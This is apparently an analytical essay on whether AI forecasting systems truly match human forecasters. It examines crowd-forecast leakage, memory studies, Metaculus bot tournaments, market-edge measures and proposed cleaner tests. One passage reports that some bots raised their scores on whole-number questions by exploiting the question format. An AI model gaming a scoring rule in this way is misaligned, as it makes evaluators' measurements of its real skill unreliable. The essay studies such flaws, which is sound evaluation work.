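This is the score the model could expect if *c* were the true probability, and it is highest when *p* equals *c*. With the crowd at 60%, a forecast of 60% scores 2.9 and a forecast of 80% scores −12.2. If the true chance were 80%, the 80% forecast would have an expected score of 27.8 against real outcomes, compared with 14.6 for the 60% forecast. Wilson acknowledged that the method penalises a bot for being better than the crowd, but it gives an answer immediately and with less noise.

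On 230 other open questions, the best new prompt raised GPT-4.1's score from 15.0 to 21.5, out of a possible 38.8. But in the live bot tournament in autumn 2025, which used a different scoring scale, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.76 points per question with the optimised prompt and 4.71 with the ordinary one, over about 350 questions. Metaculus published a follow-up report on the experiment in May 2026.

Some of the crowd forecasts may have been out of date, the tournament may have had different kinds of questions, or the two-point difference may be luck. But the result also fits a simple explanation, that the prompt made GPT-4.1 forecast more like the crowd without giving it the crowd's knowledge. A model can get the crowd's accuracy on a new question by seeing the crowd's forecast for it, but not just by resembling the crowd in general. Accidental exposure is therefore a more serious problem for parity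 claims than deliberate training, although deliberate training looks more suspicious.

### What the 2026 memory studies measured

Recent studies of memory in AI forecasting have mostly tested whether models remember outcomes. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can ignore what they have learned. They gave nine models about 200 Metaculus questions that had resolved before all the models' cutoffs and about 275 that had resolved after them, and told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Models that followed this instruction should have done about equally well on both sets, but it removed only 48% of their advantage on the older questions.

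It removed 91% of the advantage on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. The researchers think this is because heavily reported events are harder to suppress. Reading the models' explanations didn't help to detect the problem either. Among models trained specifically for reasoning, 98.8% of explanations didn't mention later information, yet these models kept a larger advantage on the older questions than the others did (0.097 Brier points against 0.067).

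The older questions might have been easier, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff was around the end of that quarter, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was in September, scored 0.204. On later questions, which resolved after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. This is fairly convincing evidence of memory, though it comes from only two models.

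A model trained on text from late 2024 could have seen the final crowd forecasts as well as the outcomes. Those forecasts are often close to 0 or 100% by the time a question resolves. Remembering either would improve the model's score in the same way, so a better score may not come from memory of outcomes alone. The study suggests that telling a model to disregard any crowd forecasts it remembers would be a poor control, although nobody seems to have tested that instruction.

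Douven found a similar advantage on Manifold questions. All 11 models with enough questions on both sides of their cutoffs were right more often about questions that resolved before the cutoff, by 5 to 26 percentage points. This distorted comparisons between models. The average forecast of five small models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than that of ten large commercial models on the full set, but only 8.9% worse on the clean set. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second on the full set but ninth on the clean set. Douven warns that 94 questions are too few to rank individual models reliably.

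Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found much less benefit from remembered outcomes. They gave six models the bare text of 3,000 Polymarket questions, with no search. The four Claude models had Brier scores, where lower is better, between 0.196 and 0.220 on questions that resolved by the end of 2024, and between 0.183 and 0.192 on those that resolved after June 2025. If remembered outcomes had helped a lot, the older questions should have had the better scores. However, the newer questions had more lopsided outcomes, which makes a low Brier score easier to get and may have hidden some of the effect.

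Their dividing line is also doubtful. They call the newer questions "post-cutoff" for all the Claude models, but they list cutoffs after June 2025 for three of the four. The latest cutoff is January 2026, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and about 42% of the "post-cutoff" questions that model answered had resolved before then.

The researchers did find one sign of memory. Claude models tended to do better on heavily traded markets than on lightly traded ones among the older questions, but worse among the newer questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had an advantage of 0.026 on heavily traded markets among the older questions and a disadvantage of 0.019 among the newer ones. The researchers conclude that the models remembered prominent events. People also quote the prices of heavily traded markets most, so remembered prices might have contributed. The study didn't test this, because it didn't compare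 any forecast with a market price.

### Can models recall the crowd's number?

These studies offer some indirect evidence that models don't recall crowd forecasts very well. A model that remembered the price at its cutoff and repeated it would have scored as well as that price. In Douven's data, every model scored much worse, with a Brier score between 1.61 and 2.64 times as high as that of the price at its cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.273, against 0.132 for the price, even though three-quarters of the questions had resolved before its cutoff. Its training text could have included both the closing price and the answer for those questions, yet its forecasts were on the right side of 50% for only 70% of them.

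Douven takes the comparison as evidence that traders combine information better than the models do. It is also evidence against the models copying forecasts wholesale from memory. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a similar gap for better-known questions. Three models answered 568 resolved Metaculus questions from 2019 to 2025 and scored between 0.161 and 0.183, while the crowd scored 0.084.

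Training data might still give a model a vague indication that people thought an event unlikely, which could improve its forecast a little. But the systems behind the 2026 parity claims can generally search, and some get the market price in their prompts, so training data is probably their least important source of human forecasts.

Spiro also comes closest to direct evidence that models have absorbed something from human forecasters. For each of five subject areas, such as technology and health, Spiro measured how much the models and the Metaculus crowd overestimated the chance that events would happen. The two patterns were very similar on questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 (r = 0.87, p = 0.053), but not on later questions (r = −0.28). Spiro interprets this as a sign that the models inherited human biases from their training text, but calls the analysis suggestive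 rather than conclusive.

The comparison covers only five subject areas, and the change between the periods was not significant. Outcomes that surprised humans and models alike could also explain the similarity. If fewer technology events happened than anyone expected, everyone who forecast them would appear to have overestimated technology, whether or not they had seen each other's forecasts. The paper gives only one set of model biases for both periods, and about three-quarters of the questions came from the earlier one. Shared surprises could therefore have produced both the strong match before ChatGPT and the weak one after it. Even if the models did inherit human biases, they could have picked them up from newspapers without ever seeing a Metaculus forecast.

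### A test for remembered forecasts

A better test would use questions that were trading well before a model's cutoff and were still unresolved when the developer released it. With search off and no price in the prompt, the model would give a forecast *f*. Let m₀ be the crowd forecast at the cutoff and m₁ the crowd forecast six months later. Then

|f − m₁| − |f − m₀|

is positive when the model is closer to the old crowd than to the newer one. If the crowd moved from 30% to 55% and the model says 35%, the result is 20 − 5 = 15 points.

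A positive result wouldn't be enough, because a model that had read the same news as the old crowd, but none of its forecasts, would also tend to agree with it. Researchers would therefore need questions that nobody had traded or forecast in public, matched to the traded ones by subject, deadline and amount of news coverage. These would have no crowd forecast, so a panel of people would have to forecast them privately on both dates. If the average result was 15 points on the traded questions and 9 on the untraded ones, the 6-point difference would be a rough estimate of the effect of published forecasts.

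Recruiting the panel would be expensive, and researchers would have to do it before the model's cutoff. A cheaper test could check whether the model reproduces crowd forecasts that would be hard to reach from the news alone. For example, one large bet on a Manifold market with little trading might hold the price at 70% while Polymarket traders put the same event at 40%. A model trained only on the news would be unlikely to forecast 70%. If a model's forecasts were repeatedly close to such prices, those prices were probably in its training data.

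No published study appears to have run either version. Douven has made available most of the data needed for the first comparison, including forecasts made without search and the Manifold price at each model's cutoff, but has so far used those prices only to compare accuracy.

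## Contests in which the human forecasts were hidden

It's hard to keep human forecasts away from a system that can search the web. In Metaculus's bot tournaments, now part of a programme called FutureEval, the company's professional forecasters, the Pros, answer some of the same questions as the bots, but in a private contest that the bots can't see.

Metaculus designed its contest to keep bots from copying human forecasts. It wrote in 2024 that a bot that repeated the crowd forecast "would do extremely well, while not being able to reason". It therefore hid everyone's forecasts while a question was open, and it preferred questions whose probabilities a bot couldn't easily look up. It also proposed halving a question's weight the second time the question was asked, partly because forecasts on the first version would be public by then.

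### The spring 2026 contest

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the results of the tournament that ran from 7 January to 15 April. Metaculus gave 173 bots 327 questions and annulled 30 of the questions, leaving 297. A new question opened every two hours, and the bots had 90 minutes to answer it. Just over half were yes-or-no questions, which the bots answered with a probability. The others called for a number, such as Tesla's first-quarter deliveries, or a choice between several options.

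Each week, Metaculus randomly chose some of the upcoming questions for ten Pros to answer as well, and 99 of those questions counted. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, but nobody else could see them. The bots had the last 90 minutes of the three days, and Metaculus scored the forecasts that stood at closing time. This gave the bots a slight advantage over any Pro who answered on the first day and didn't return, because the bots could use news up to three days more recent. But the Pros had far longer to think.

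The main comparison is between a team of all ten Pros and a team of ten bots. Metaculus chose the ten bots that ranked highest on the questions the Pros did not answer. Ranking them on the shared questions would have selected some bots that were merely lucky on those questions, and their luck would have inflated the bot team's score.

### Peer scores and head-to-head scores

FutureEval uses a peer score instead of the Brier score. The peer score compares the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome with the logarithms for all the other forecasters. All participants' scores add up to zero, so a score of zero is average.

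A head-to-head score is a peer score with only two participants. When the answer is yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot probability / human probability).

When the answer is No, the formula uses the probabilities the forecasters gave to No. Suppose the bots forecast 60% and the Pros 75%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75) = −22.3. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.40/0.25) = 47.0. If 75% was the right probability, the bots would lose 5.0 points per question on average.

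Hiding the Pros' forecasts mattered because a bot team that copied them exactly would score zero on every question.

### Six contests

These are the bot team's scores against the Pros in every contest so far. Negative numbers mean the Pros did better.

| Contest | Average score per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
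| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, and the interval in the last row is the one that this p-value implies.

The bots didn't visibly improve in the first year. Their scores fell in 2025, though the contests had changed. According to Metaculus, the 2024 contests had only yes-or-no questions, and the Pros' lead tended to be larger on the numeric and multiple-choice questions it added later. By the second quarter of 2025, the Pros' lead was far too large to attribute to chance (Metaculus reported p = 0.00001).

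By spring 2026, the Pros' lead had almost disappeared. A score of −1.25 means that when the Pros gave the actual outcome a probability of 60%, the bots typically gave it about 59.3%. At the mid-2025 score, the bots would have given it 49%.

The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but the change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784), so it isn't good evidence of further progress. The summer result is also less precise, and even the spring interval allows for a Pro lead of nearly five points. That is how much the team forecasting 60% in the example above would lose to a team whose 75% forecast was exactly right.

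Metaculus also found that the Pros had the better score on 64% of the spring questions. That figure mostly reflects the pattern of the scores, because a team that is slightly bolder than its rival can win most questions without being more accurate overall. Suppose the Pros give an unlikely event 3% and the bots give it 7%. The bots lose 4.2 points if the event doesn't happen but gain 84.7 if it does, which makes up for twenty such losses.

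Copying the Pros can't explain any of this near-equality, because their forecasts weren't in a prompt, on a web page or in any training data. No other parity claim discussed so far compares models with human forecasts that were hidden in this way.

### One bot against one Pro

The Pros did better as individuals than as a team. In spring, nine of the ten Pros took the top nine places on the shared questions. The best bot, GreeneiBot2, came tenth, another bot eleventh, and the last Pro twelfth. In summer, according to Wilson, Pros took the top four places but only six of the top ten.

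Metaculus warns that these rankings are noisier than the team result because, with so many entrants, some will place too high or too low by luck. The rankings also use total points, so a bot loses ground whenever it leaves a question unanswered. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 spring questions and came fifteenth, but its average score would have put it fifth.

Even so, the difference between the individual and team results is probably real. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Pooling helped the bots, as it usually helps people. It may have helped the Pros less, because they had already read one another's forecasts and so had fewer independent errors to cancel. Almost any single Pro would still have been a better choice than a single bot in spring, but the choice was closer by summer.

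Adding more bots to a team helps only up to a point. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, so the claim of near-equality applies to a small group of the best bots.

A bot called cassi came fourteenth in spring, behind all ten Pros. It was presumably entered by Cassi, the company whose later system led ForecastBench in July. The result is only weak evidence that Cassi's system does worse when it isn't given a human forecast. The confidence interval for the bot's average score runs from 9.7 to 25.2, which includes the averages of nine of the ten Pros, and the bot predates the ForecastBench entry that overtook the superforecasters.

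### What the bots could still have seen

Metaculus describes FutureEval as "guaranteed leak-proof", but it means only that the answers can't leak. Hiding ten people's forecasts doesn't hide everybody's.

The forecasts of ordinary Metaculus users may have been the easiest for bots to copy. Metaculus said when it announced the spring tournament that most questions would come from its regular feed, so that it could compare the bots with its crowd. For summer, it promised a mix of questions from the main site and questions written for the tournament. In 2024, Metaculus had given bots the questions from its public cup before the crowd forecast became visible, but the 2026 announcements don't mention this precaution. Unless Metaculus kept it, a bot could have looked up the crowd forecast for some questions, and we don't know how close to the Pros a bot would have scored by copying that forecast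 alone. Metaculus could answer this by publishing the crowd's head-to-head score against the Pros.

The bots could also have found odds on the same events elsewhere. The spring questions included whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May. Some bots did look for similar questions and market prices, according to their makers' answers in Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*.

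Some evidence suggests that the bots' scores didn't depend mainly on published odds. Metaculus runs its own bots with a standard prompt, and in spring it entered eight models, each in a standard version and a version that reasoned for longer. The longer-reasoning version did better in all eight pairs (p = 0.004, though the pairs answered the same questions and so weren't fully independent). GPT-5.1, for example, scored 11.3 with longer reasoning and 4.6 in the standard version. Both versions used the same news service, so they should have been about equally likely to find human forecasts. The difference must come from how they used the material, although this might include making better use of any odds they found.

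Metaculus also ran an older model, DeepSeek-R1, with various search services and once with no research. The version with AskNews, the usual news service, scored 3.2, higher than the version without research, but their confidence intervals overlapped. If quoted odds had helped a lot, removing search should have lowered the score more clearly. This is only modest evidence, because a stronger model might search better. None of Metaculus's own bots finished in the top ten, so the bots on the team may have worked quite differently.

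The results by question type also differ from what we would expect if the bots had copied human forecasts. In spring, the bot team trailed the Pros by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice ones, but it led by 3.5 on numeric questions. A numeric question requires a full probability distribution, and few public sites offer one to copy. Metaculus advises against drawing strong conclusions from these figures because they rest on so few questions. The question format could also explain part of the numeric lead. Some bots had raised their scores on questions with whole-number answers by putting no probability on the fractions in between, which is hard to do by hand on the website. Metaculus changed the question type when it noticed this, but it may not have caught every case.

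### What the Pros could see

The Pros could use the same web as the bots and had three days to read it. They could presumably look at Polymarket, the news and the public Metaculus forecasts whenever these existed. Market prices visible to both teams could therefore have narrowed the gap between their scores, as they may have on ForecastBench.

The teams' forecasts may have become more alike by spring. The spring interval was less than half as wide as the one from mid-2025, although the number of questions was about the same (99 and 93), so the gap between the teams must have varied much less from question to question. We would expect this if the bots had become nearly as good as the Pros, but also if both teams had started to rely on the same public numbers. The interval had widened again by summer.

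AI could also have influenced the human forecasters. De Neufville writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. Metaculus hid the bots' forecasts from the Pros, but a Pro could still have asked a chatbot about the question. If several did, the bots and Pros would have performed nearly equally partly because the Pros followed the models. A bot would then have matched a human with AI assistance, which is arguably a higher standard, but we would learn less about how bots compare with unaided people.

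The contests show that a team of good bots can match a team of professionals without seeing the professionals' forecasts, but not that it could do so without seeing any human forecasts. Much of the bots' skill is probably independent of those forecasts, given the reasoning pairs and the numeric questions, but nobody has measured how much.

### The Metaculus Cup

People who make claims about AI forecasting often cite a different contest, the Metaculus Cup. Alexander cited it alongside ForecastBench to support his November claim about AI forecasters. The Cup is Metaculus's most popular tournament for people, with a prize pool of $5,000. Bots can enter but can't win money.

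AI forecasters did well in 2026. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring Cup and an AI from the forecasting company Preseen came third. Because there were only about fifty questions, he considered humans and AIs to be in "a statistical dead heat". De Neufville, who works for Preseen, reported that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, which was still running. A bot called laertes was first with 661 points, and the best human had 621.

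In the Cup, however, entrants can see the crowd forecast for most of the time that counts toward their scores. Metaculus hides it only when a question first opens, for a period that varies between questions and tournaments. In the Cup's predecessor in 2024, Metaculus typically hid it for one to three days. After that, entrants can easily copy it, and a tip on the Cup's page in 2025 encouraged them to "check the comments and community forecasts for additional insights".

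The scoring also covers the period when the crowd forecast is visible. When Metaculus launched the Cup series, it said that the forecasting prize would depend on time-averaged scores and that some questions might stay open for the whole tournament. If a question is open for 30 days and the crowd forecast is hidden for the first three, 90% of the score comes from days when anyone can read the forecast.

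Copying the crowd is also a strong strategy. According to Metaculus, its crowd forecast has ranked in the top ten on the site's overall leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. A bot that made a reasonable forecast in the first few days and then copied the crowd might therefore finish near the top of the Cup, though it would be less likely to come first. Metaculus points out that a bot that submits 50% until the crowd forecast appears would score quite poorly, which leaves room for better forecasters to build a lead.

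This doesn't mean that the leading bots copied. Their human rivals could see the same number. Two of the summer leaders, laertes and manticAI, had also been on the bot team that nearly matched the Pros in spring, and their FutureEval results make their places in the Cup more believable. But the Cup itself adds little evidence about independent skill, and de Neufville himself calls its results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

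A high rank in the Cup can also reflect answering more questions than other entrants did. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, the Metaculus review from May, reports that the site's own bot running Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring Cup, about the top 3%. Among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it also ranked 33rd, slightly below the middle. Most of the people it beat had skipped at least a quarter of the questions.

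The Cup would be more informative if its leaderboard used spot scores, which Metaculus already has. A spot score counts only the forecast standing at one moment, normally when the crowd forecast is revealed, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. The leaderboard would then rank people and bots on forecasts they made before they could see the crowd's, though they could still have looked at other sites.

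## Do models add anything to the market price?

Paleka and colleagues propose giving the system the crowd forecast, rather than hiding it, and measuring the system's edge, which is how much it improves on that forecast. This tests whether the system adds information, but not how well it would forecast alone.

### Three measures of an edge

The simplest measure is the difference in Brier score. For a market price *m*, a forecast *f* and an outcome *y*, the edge on one question is

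(m − y)² − (f − y)².

If the price is 60%, the forecast is 70% and the event happens, the edge is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. If the event doesn't happen, it is −0.13.

This measure is less useful for ranking systems. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* points out that comparing every system with the same prices on the same questions leaves their order unchanged. In ForecastBench's July 2024 round, all 130 model set-ups did worse than the price, and 14 of the top 15 had the price in their prompts, including the version of GPT-4o that came first. Copying the price still wins such a ranking when no system can beat it, so what matters is whether a system's edge over the price is above zero.

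A forecaster can also know something the market doesn't and still have a worse Brier score. A regression can detect this. It fits

logit P(y = 1) = a + b·logit(m) + c·logit(f),

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. If the price already reflects everything in the model's forecast, *c* is zero. If *c* is above zero, the forecast helps to predict the outcome even when the price is known. With a = 0, b = 0.8 and c = 0.4, for example, a price of 60% and a forecast of 80% combine to give 71%.

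If the market is overconfident, blending its price with a constant 50% can improve accuracy, even though the constant contains no information about the question. The regression avoids this problem by correcting overconfidence through *b*. A constant 50% adds nothing to its prediction because logit(0.5) is zero.

But *c* is hard to estimate, especially when the forecast and the price are nearly the same and the regression can't separate their effects. When Vaticinus Research, the company behind the preprint, ranked set-ups by *c* on random halves of the questions, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. The company prefers to measure how much the forecast improves the regression's fit, after subtracting the small improvement that even a useless forecast would produce by chance.

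The third measure is trading profit after costs, and Paleka and colleagues recommend it as the final test of a system. Suppose the best offers on a Kalshi contract are 34 cents to buy and 40 cents to sell, a midpoint of 37%. A buyer pays 40 cents plus a fee. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) gives the fee for *C* contracts at price *p* as 0.07·C·p(1 − p), which is about 1.7 cents per contract here. The buyer makes money on average only if the true chance is above 41.7%, nearly five points above the midpoint. So a system can have real information and still be unable to profit from it.

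### Old prices and other markets' prices

All three measures can mislead if the forecast is more recent than the price. If researchers record the price on Monday, a court rules on Wednesday and the system forecasts on Thursday, the system can beat the price just by reading Wednesday's news.

This may explain part of a striking result from Vaticinus Research. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds from 2024 to 2026, adding forecasts from the organisers' own models improved the regression's fit by about 0.001 on a logarithmic scale, with no upward trend. Adding forecasts from individual superforecasters, who took part only in the 2024 round, improved it by about 0.09. If the price gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, a model's forecast would typically raise that to 60.1%, and a superforecaster's would raise it to 66%.

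However, the company seems to have used the freeze value, which was ten days old, as the market price. On 56 questions, it reports a Brier score of 0.131 for the market and 0.087 for the superforecaster median, a lead of 0.044. Dominus's comparison with the due-date price gave a lead of only 0.017, so ten extra days of news probably explain much of the superforecasters' apparent advantage.

This criticism applies less to the result for the models, because they added almost nothing even to an old price, which should be easier to improve on. But that result comes from a company preprint and mostly covers simple prompts. Systems from outside teams added slightly more, about 0.004, though that advantage depended on a single good round.

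A model's apparent edge over a market can also come from another market's price. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculated what a trader would have earned on Kalshi by believing Polymarket's prices. The profit before fees was 73 cents per dollar on the national US presidential contest and 49 cents in the battleground states. A system that looked up Polymarket's prices would have seemed to add a good deal of information to Kalshi's.

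Polymarket wasn't better in governors' races, where a trader who believed Kalshi and bet against Polymarket made 23 cents per dollar. Researchers can account for information in other markets by adding their prices to the regression, but they need to know which prices the system could have found. Even when researchers openly give the system one price, they still need to check what else it read.

### A blend that beat the market

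The best evidence that a model can add information to the market price comes from the AIA Forecaster, Bridgewater's news-searching system. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025) tested it on 322 markets in politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025. Taking five dates from each market gave 1,610 questions. The system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111 (lower is better; p = 0.057), so the market was probably the better forecaster.

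The researchers then looked for the weighted average of the system's forecast and the market price that had the best Brier score. The best average gave the system 33% of the weight, with a 95% interval from 12% to 47%, and scored 0.106, better than either alone. Because this was a plain average and not the logit regression, some of the gain could have come from correcting overconfident prices. The interval may also be too narrow, since five questions from one market share a single outcome.

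This was a backtest, so later news may have reached the system. The researchers estimate that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date. That figure measures outcome leakage and doesn't count human forecasts. On ForecastBench questions, removing every forecast their checker flagged changed the score from 0.1159 to 0.1161, but the researchers don't report the blend's score with those forecasts removed.

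The blend's gain is small enough for leakage to matter. If the system had known the answer to about 8% of the questions and its other forecasts had neither helped nor hurt, a 33% weight would have produced the whole gain. The system runs ten agents on each question, and each can search several times, so leaks could reach far more than 1.65% of questions, but most leaks would presumably reveal less than the answer.

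Alur and colleagues blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets in some of their tests, though the main text doesn't say whether they did so for these 1,610 questions. If the system found a later price or one from another market, that could explain the blend's gain. Finding the same market's price from the same day couldn't explain it, because blending a price with itself leaves it unchanged.

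They did block those sites and leave the price out of the prompt in a live test in August 2025. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Without search, the system scored 0.361, much worse than always answering 50%. The live test rules out outcome leakage, but the researchers don't report a score for a blend of the system's forecasts and the market price in that test.

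Two other studies also found that blending helped. In Halawi and colleagues' 2024 study, the gain was only 0.003. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) used markets on whether particular words would come up in a company's earnings call. It gave the model the market price as a starting point to evaluate, much as Paleka and colleagues propose, and the blend of the model's forecast and the price was more accurate than the price alone. But these questions are narrow and should suit a language model well.

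### Newer models that added nothing

Tao and colleagues found no such gain in ForecastGym, although their models were about a year newer. On the last date before each question closed, the four models each scored between 0.217 and 0.244. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released after the questions settled, scored 0.208, still much worse than the market.

| | AIA Forecaster | ForecastGym |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,610, from 322 markets | 144 |
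| Market's Brier score | 0.111 | 0.176 |
| System's Brier score | 0.126 | 0.219 (average of four models) |
| Blend | 0.106 (33% weight on system) | 0.189 (50%), 0.179 (20%) |

The choice of weights doesn't explain the disagreement. According to the blending formula, the AIA Forecaster would still have improved on the market at a 20% weight, with a score of about 0.107, while no weight would have helped in ForecastGym. Chance may explain some of the disagreement. ForecastGym's shortfall of 0.003 at the 20% weight is about one standard error by a rough calculation, but that result would still be somewhat surprising if the true gain were as large as AIA's.

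The difference in how the systems searched is probably more important. The AIA Forecaster's agents choose their own searches and follow up on what they find. Another agent then looks for disagreements among their forecasts and searches again to resolve them. Tao and colleagues wanted to compare models on identical evidence, so their models could read only search results collected in advance.

That restriction seems to have hurt the forecasts. Tao and colleagues had a language model examine the cases where a forecast was much less accurate than the market. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misread evidence. In one case, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales for an album. The market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. In many other cases, a different search service had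 found the missing fact, so a better search might have closed part of the gap.

The questions also differed in subject. Most of ForecastGym's were about sports and culture, while Alur and colleagues excluded sports. But excluding sports would have made the ForecastGym models look worse, because they came within 0.004 of the market on standard sports bets, and nearly all of their shortfall came from other questions.

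Timing is another possible explanation. All of ForecastGym's questions were due to close within 14 days, whereas the AIA test covered each market from its opening. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models at five points in the life of 150 Kalshi markets, without giving them the price. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 17% lower than the market's just after the markets opened, but 83% higher just before they closed. Over all five points combined, every model did worse than the market.

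The researchers suggest that models can add more to early prices because those prices reflect few traders. Leakage could produce the same pattern. Their date filter may have let later pages through, and those pages would help a model most when prices contained the least information. But leakage can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also beat the early prices and did slightly better without search.

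Lee and colleagues also found that seven of the ten models beat the market when the price was between 40% and 60%, while all ten did badly when it was close to 0 or 100%. They give no confidence intervals. If the pattern is real, ForecastGym probably helped its models by excluding questions priced below 10% or above 90% at the start, although the timing of its questions probably hurt them.

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replayed 216 Polymarket markets to nine small open-weight models, which could search only an archive of Reddit posts written before the forecast date. The plan was to compare each forecast with the market price at the same moment, which would avoid the problem of old prices. Searching improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, and the best score was 0.179. But the results don't include the market's score, so they don't show whether any model had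 an edge over the market.

The way the researchers chose questions would also have distorted the comparison. In their original pool, 83% of resolved markets had ended in No, but they chose nearly equal numbers of Yes and No. Prices that were accurate for the whole pool would look much too low on this sample. The logit regression corrects for this, because choosing questions by outcome changes only the constant *a*. But it can't correct for the researchers' decision to keep only markets where the archive contained strong evidence for the side that turned out to be right.

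### Profits and stories about profits

Tao and colleagues simulated a trader who spent a dollar on the model's side whenever its forecast differed from the price by more than five points. After the fee and half the gap between buying and selling prices, the trader lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar when selling at the next forecast date, a statistically significant loss for three of the four models. When holding until the question settled, the trader lost only 4 to 6 cents per dollar, but the uncertainty intervals ran from losses of nearly 30 cents to gains of around 20, so the test was too small to show whether holding loses money.

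Models have done no better trading with real money in the published tests. *Prediction Arena* (2026) ran a group of models on both exchanges from 9 February to 9 March 2026, and they lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. Because the models and dates were the same, the difference shows how much returns depend on the exchange and the bets available there. One month is also too short to measure skill.

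A trader can also profit without forecasting well. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), some AI agents trading US stocks beat a fund that tracks the S&P 500. But none had a significant "alpha", the return left after accounting for a trader's exposure to overall market movements. The agents also earned as much without news headlines as with them.

Anecdotal successes are far more impressive. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports one founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder claimed that his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both founders but presents no audited accounts.

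At fair odds, no betting strategy has more than about a one in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. The Kalshi story would therefore be strong evidence of an edge if an auditor confirmed it and we knew how many people had tried something similar, since people whose bots lost money are unlikely to publicize it. Even a confirmed profit might not come from better forecasts, because a fast program could make money from price differences between exchanges. Alexander offers several possible reasons for such profits, including speed, since an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person may need hours for each one.

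### Is the market too high a bar?

A system could be as good as an excellent human forecaster and still not beat the market. A price combines the judgments of many traders, and few people beat it consistently. In Dominus's test of 527 forecasters, even the superforecaster median had only a provisional lead over the market.

The AIA Forecaster may be an example. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, it scored 0.075 and the superforecasters scored 0.074, but it trailed the market by 0.015 on a harder set of 1,610 questions. These results are compatible, but the first relied partly on the market price, which the superforecasters also had. When Alur and colleagues left the price out of the prompt and blocked the main market sites, the system's score worsened to 0.085.

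So the objection is right that a system without an edge could still match good human forecasters. To address this, researchers could run the same regression on human forecasts, using the same questions and prices from the same day, and compare how much the humans and the model each add. If good forecasters also added nothing, researchers could conclude little about the model's skill from its failure to add anything. If the forecasters added a lot and the model didn't, it would be hard to argue that the two were equally good.

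Vaticinus Research tried this comparison, but it used an old market price and only one round of human forecasts. Neither ForecastGym nor the AIA test on 1,610 questions included a human panel, so neither shows whether people would have done better.

A market price can also be too easy to beat. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, no model based on polls made money against Kalshi in the presidential contests, where people had traded more than $200 million. One model clearly beat Kalshi in the House districts, but those contracts were six days old and accounted for less than a thousandth of the money traded on Kalshi's election contracts. The AIA test required at least 5,000 contracts per market, but each contract costs a dollar or less, so total trading could be under $5,000. A system that beats a market that small may have outperformed only a handful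 of people.

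## What a convincing test would need

No published test seems to show how well a leading system forecasts when it can't see any human forecasts. Such a test looks feasible because research groups have already tried most of the necessary controls separately.

### Choosing the claim and the questions

A team should first write down which claim it wants to test, because the claim determines whether a market price counts as contamination. Only a claim of independent skill requires keeping human forecasts from the model. The plan should also name the human comparison group, the scoring rule and the largest score difference that would still count as a tie. Writing this down takes almost no effort, and it stops a team from testing one claim and reporting another.

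To test for independent skill, the next step is to write new questions that nobody has forecast in public. Then no crowd forecast can reach the model through the prompt, search results or training data. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* provides the closest published example. Its benchmark, FABench, has 254 questions that language models wrote from event calendars and news, all with a forecast date of 1 July 2026. One question is whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. For questions like this, a fixed rule sets the threshold from figures that are already public, so nobody can choose a threshold to suit the outcome.

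FABench's makers ran 249 keyword searches on Polymarket and found contracts on the same event for 21 of the 254 questions, or about 8%. Only two contracts matched their questions exactly, while the other 19 used a different source for the answer or a different rule for postponements. FABench kept the matching questions because the contracts supplied a human baseline, but a team testing independent skill could use the same search to discard them. It would also need to search Kalshi, Metaculus, Manifold, bookmakers and trackers such as FedWatch.

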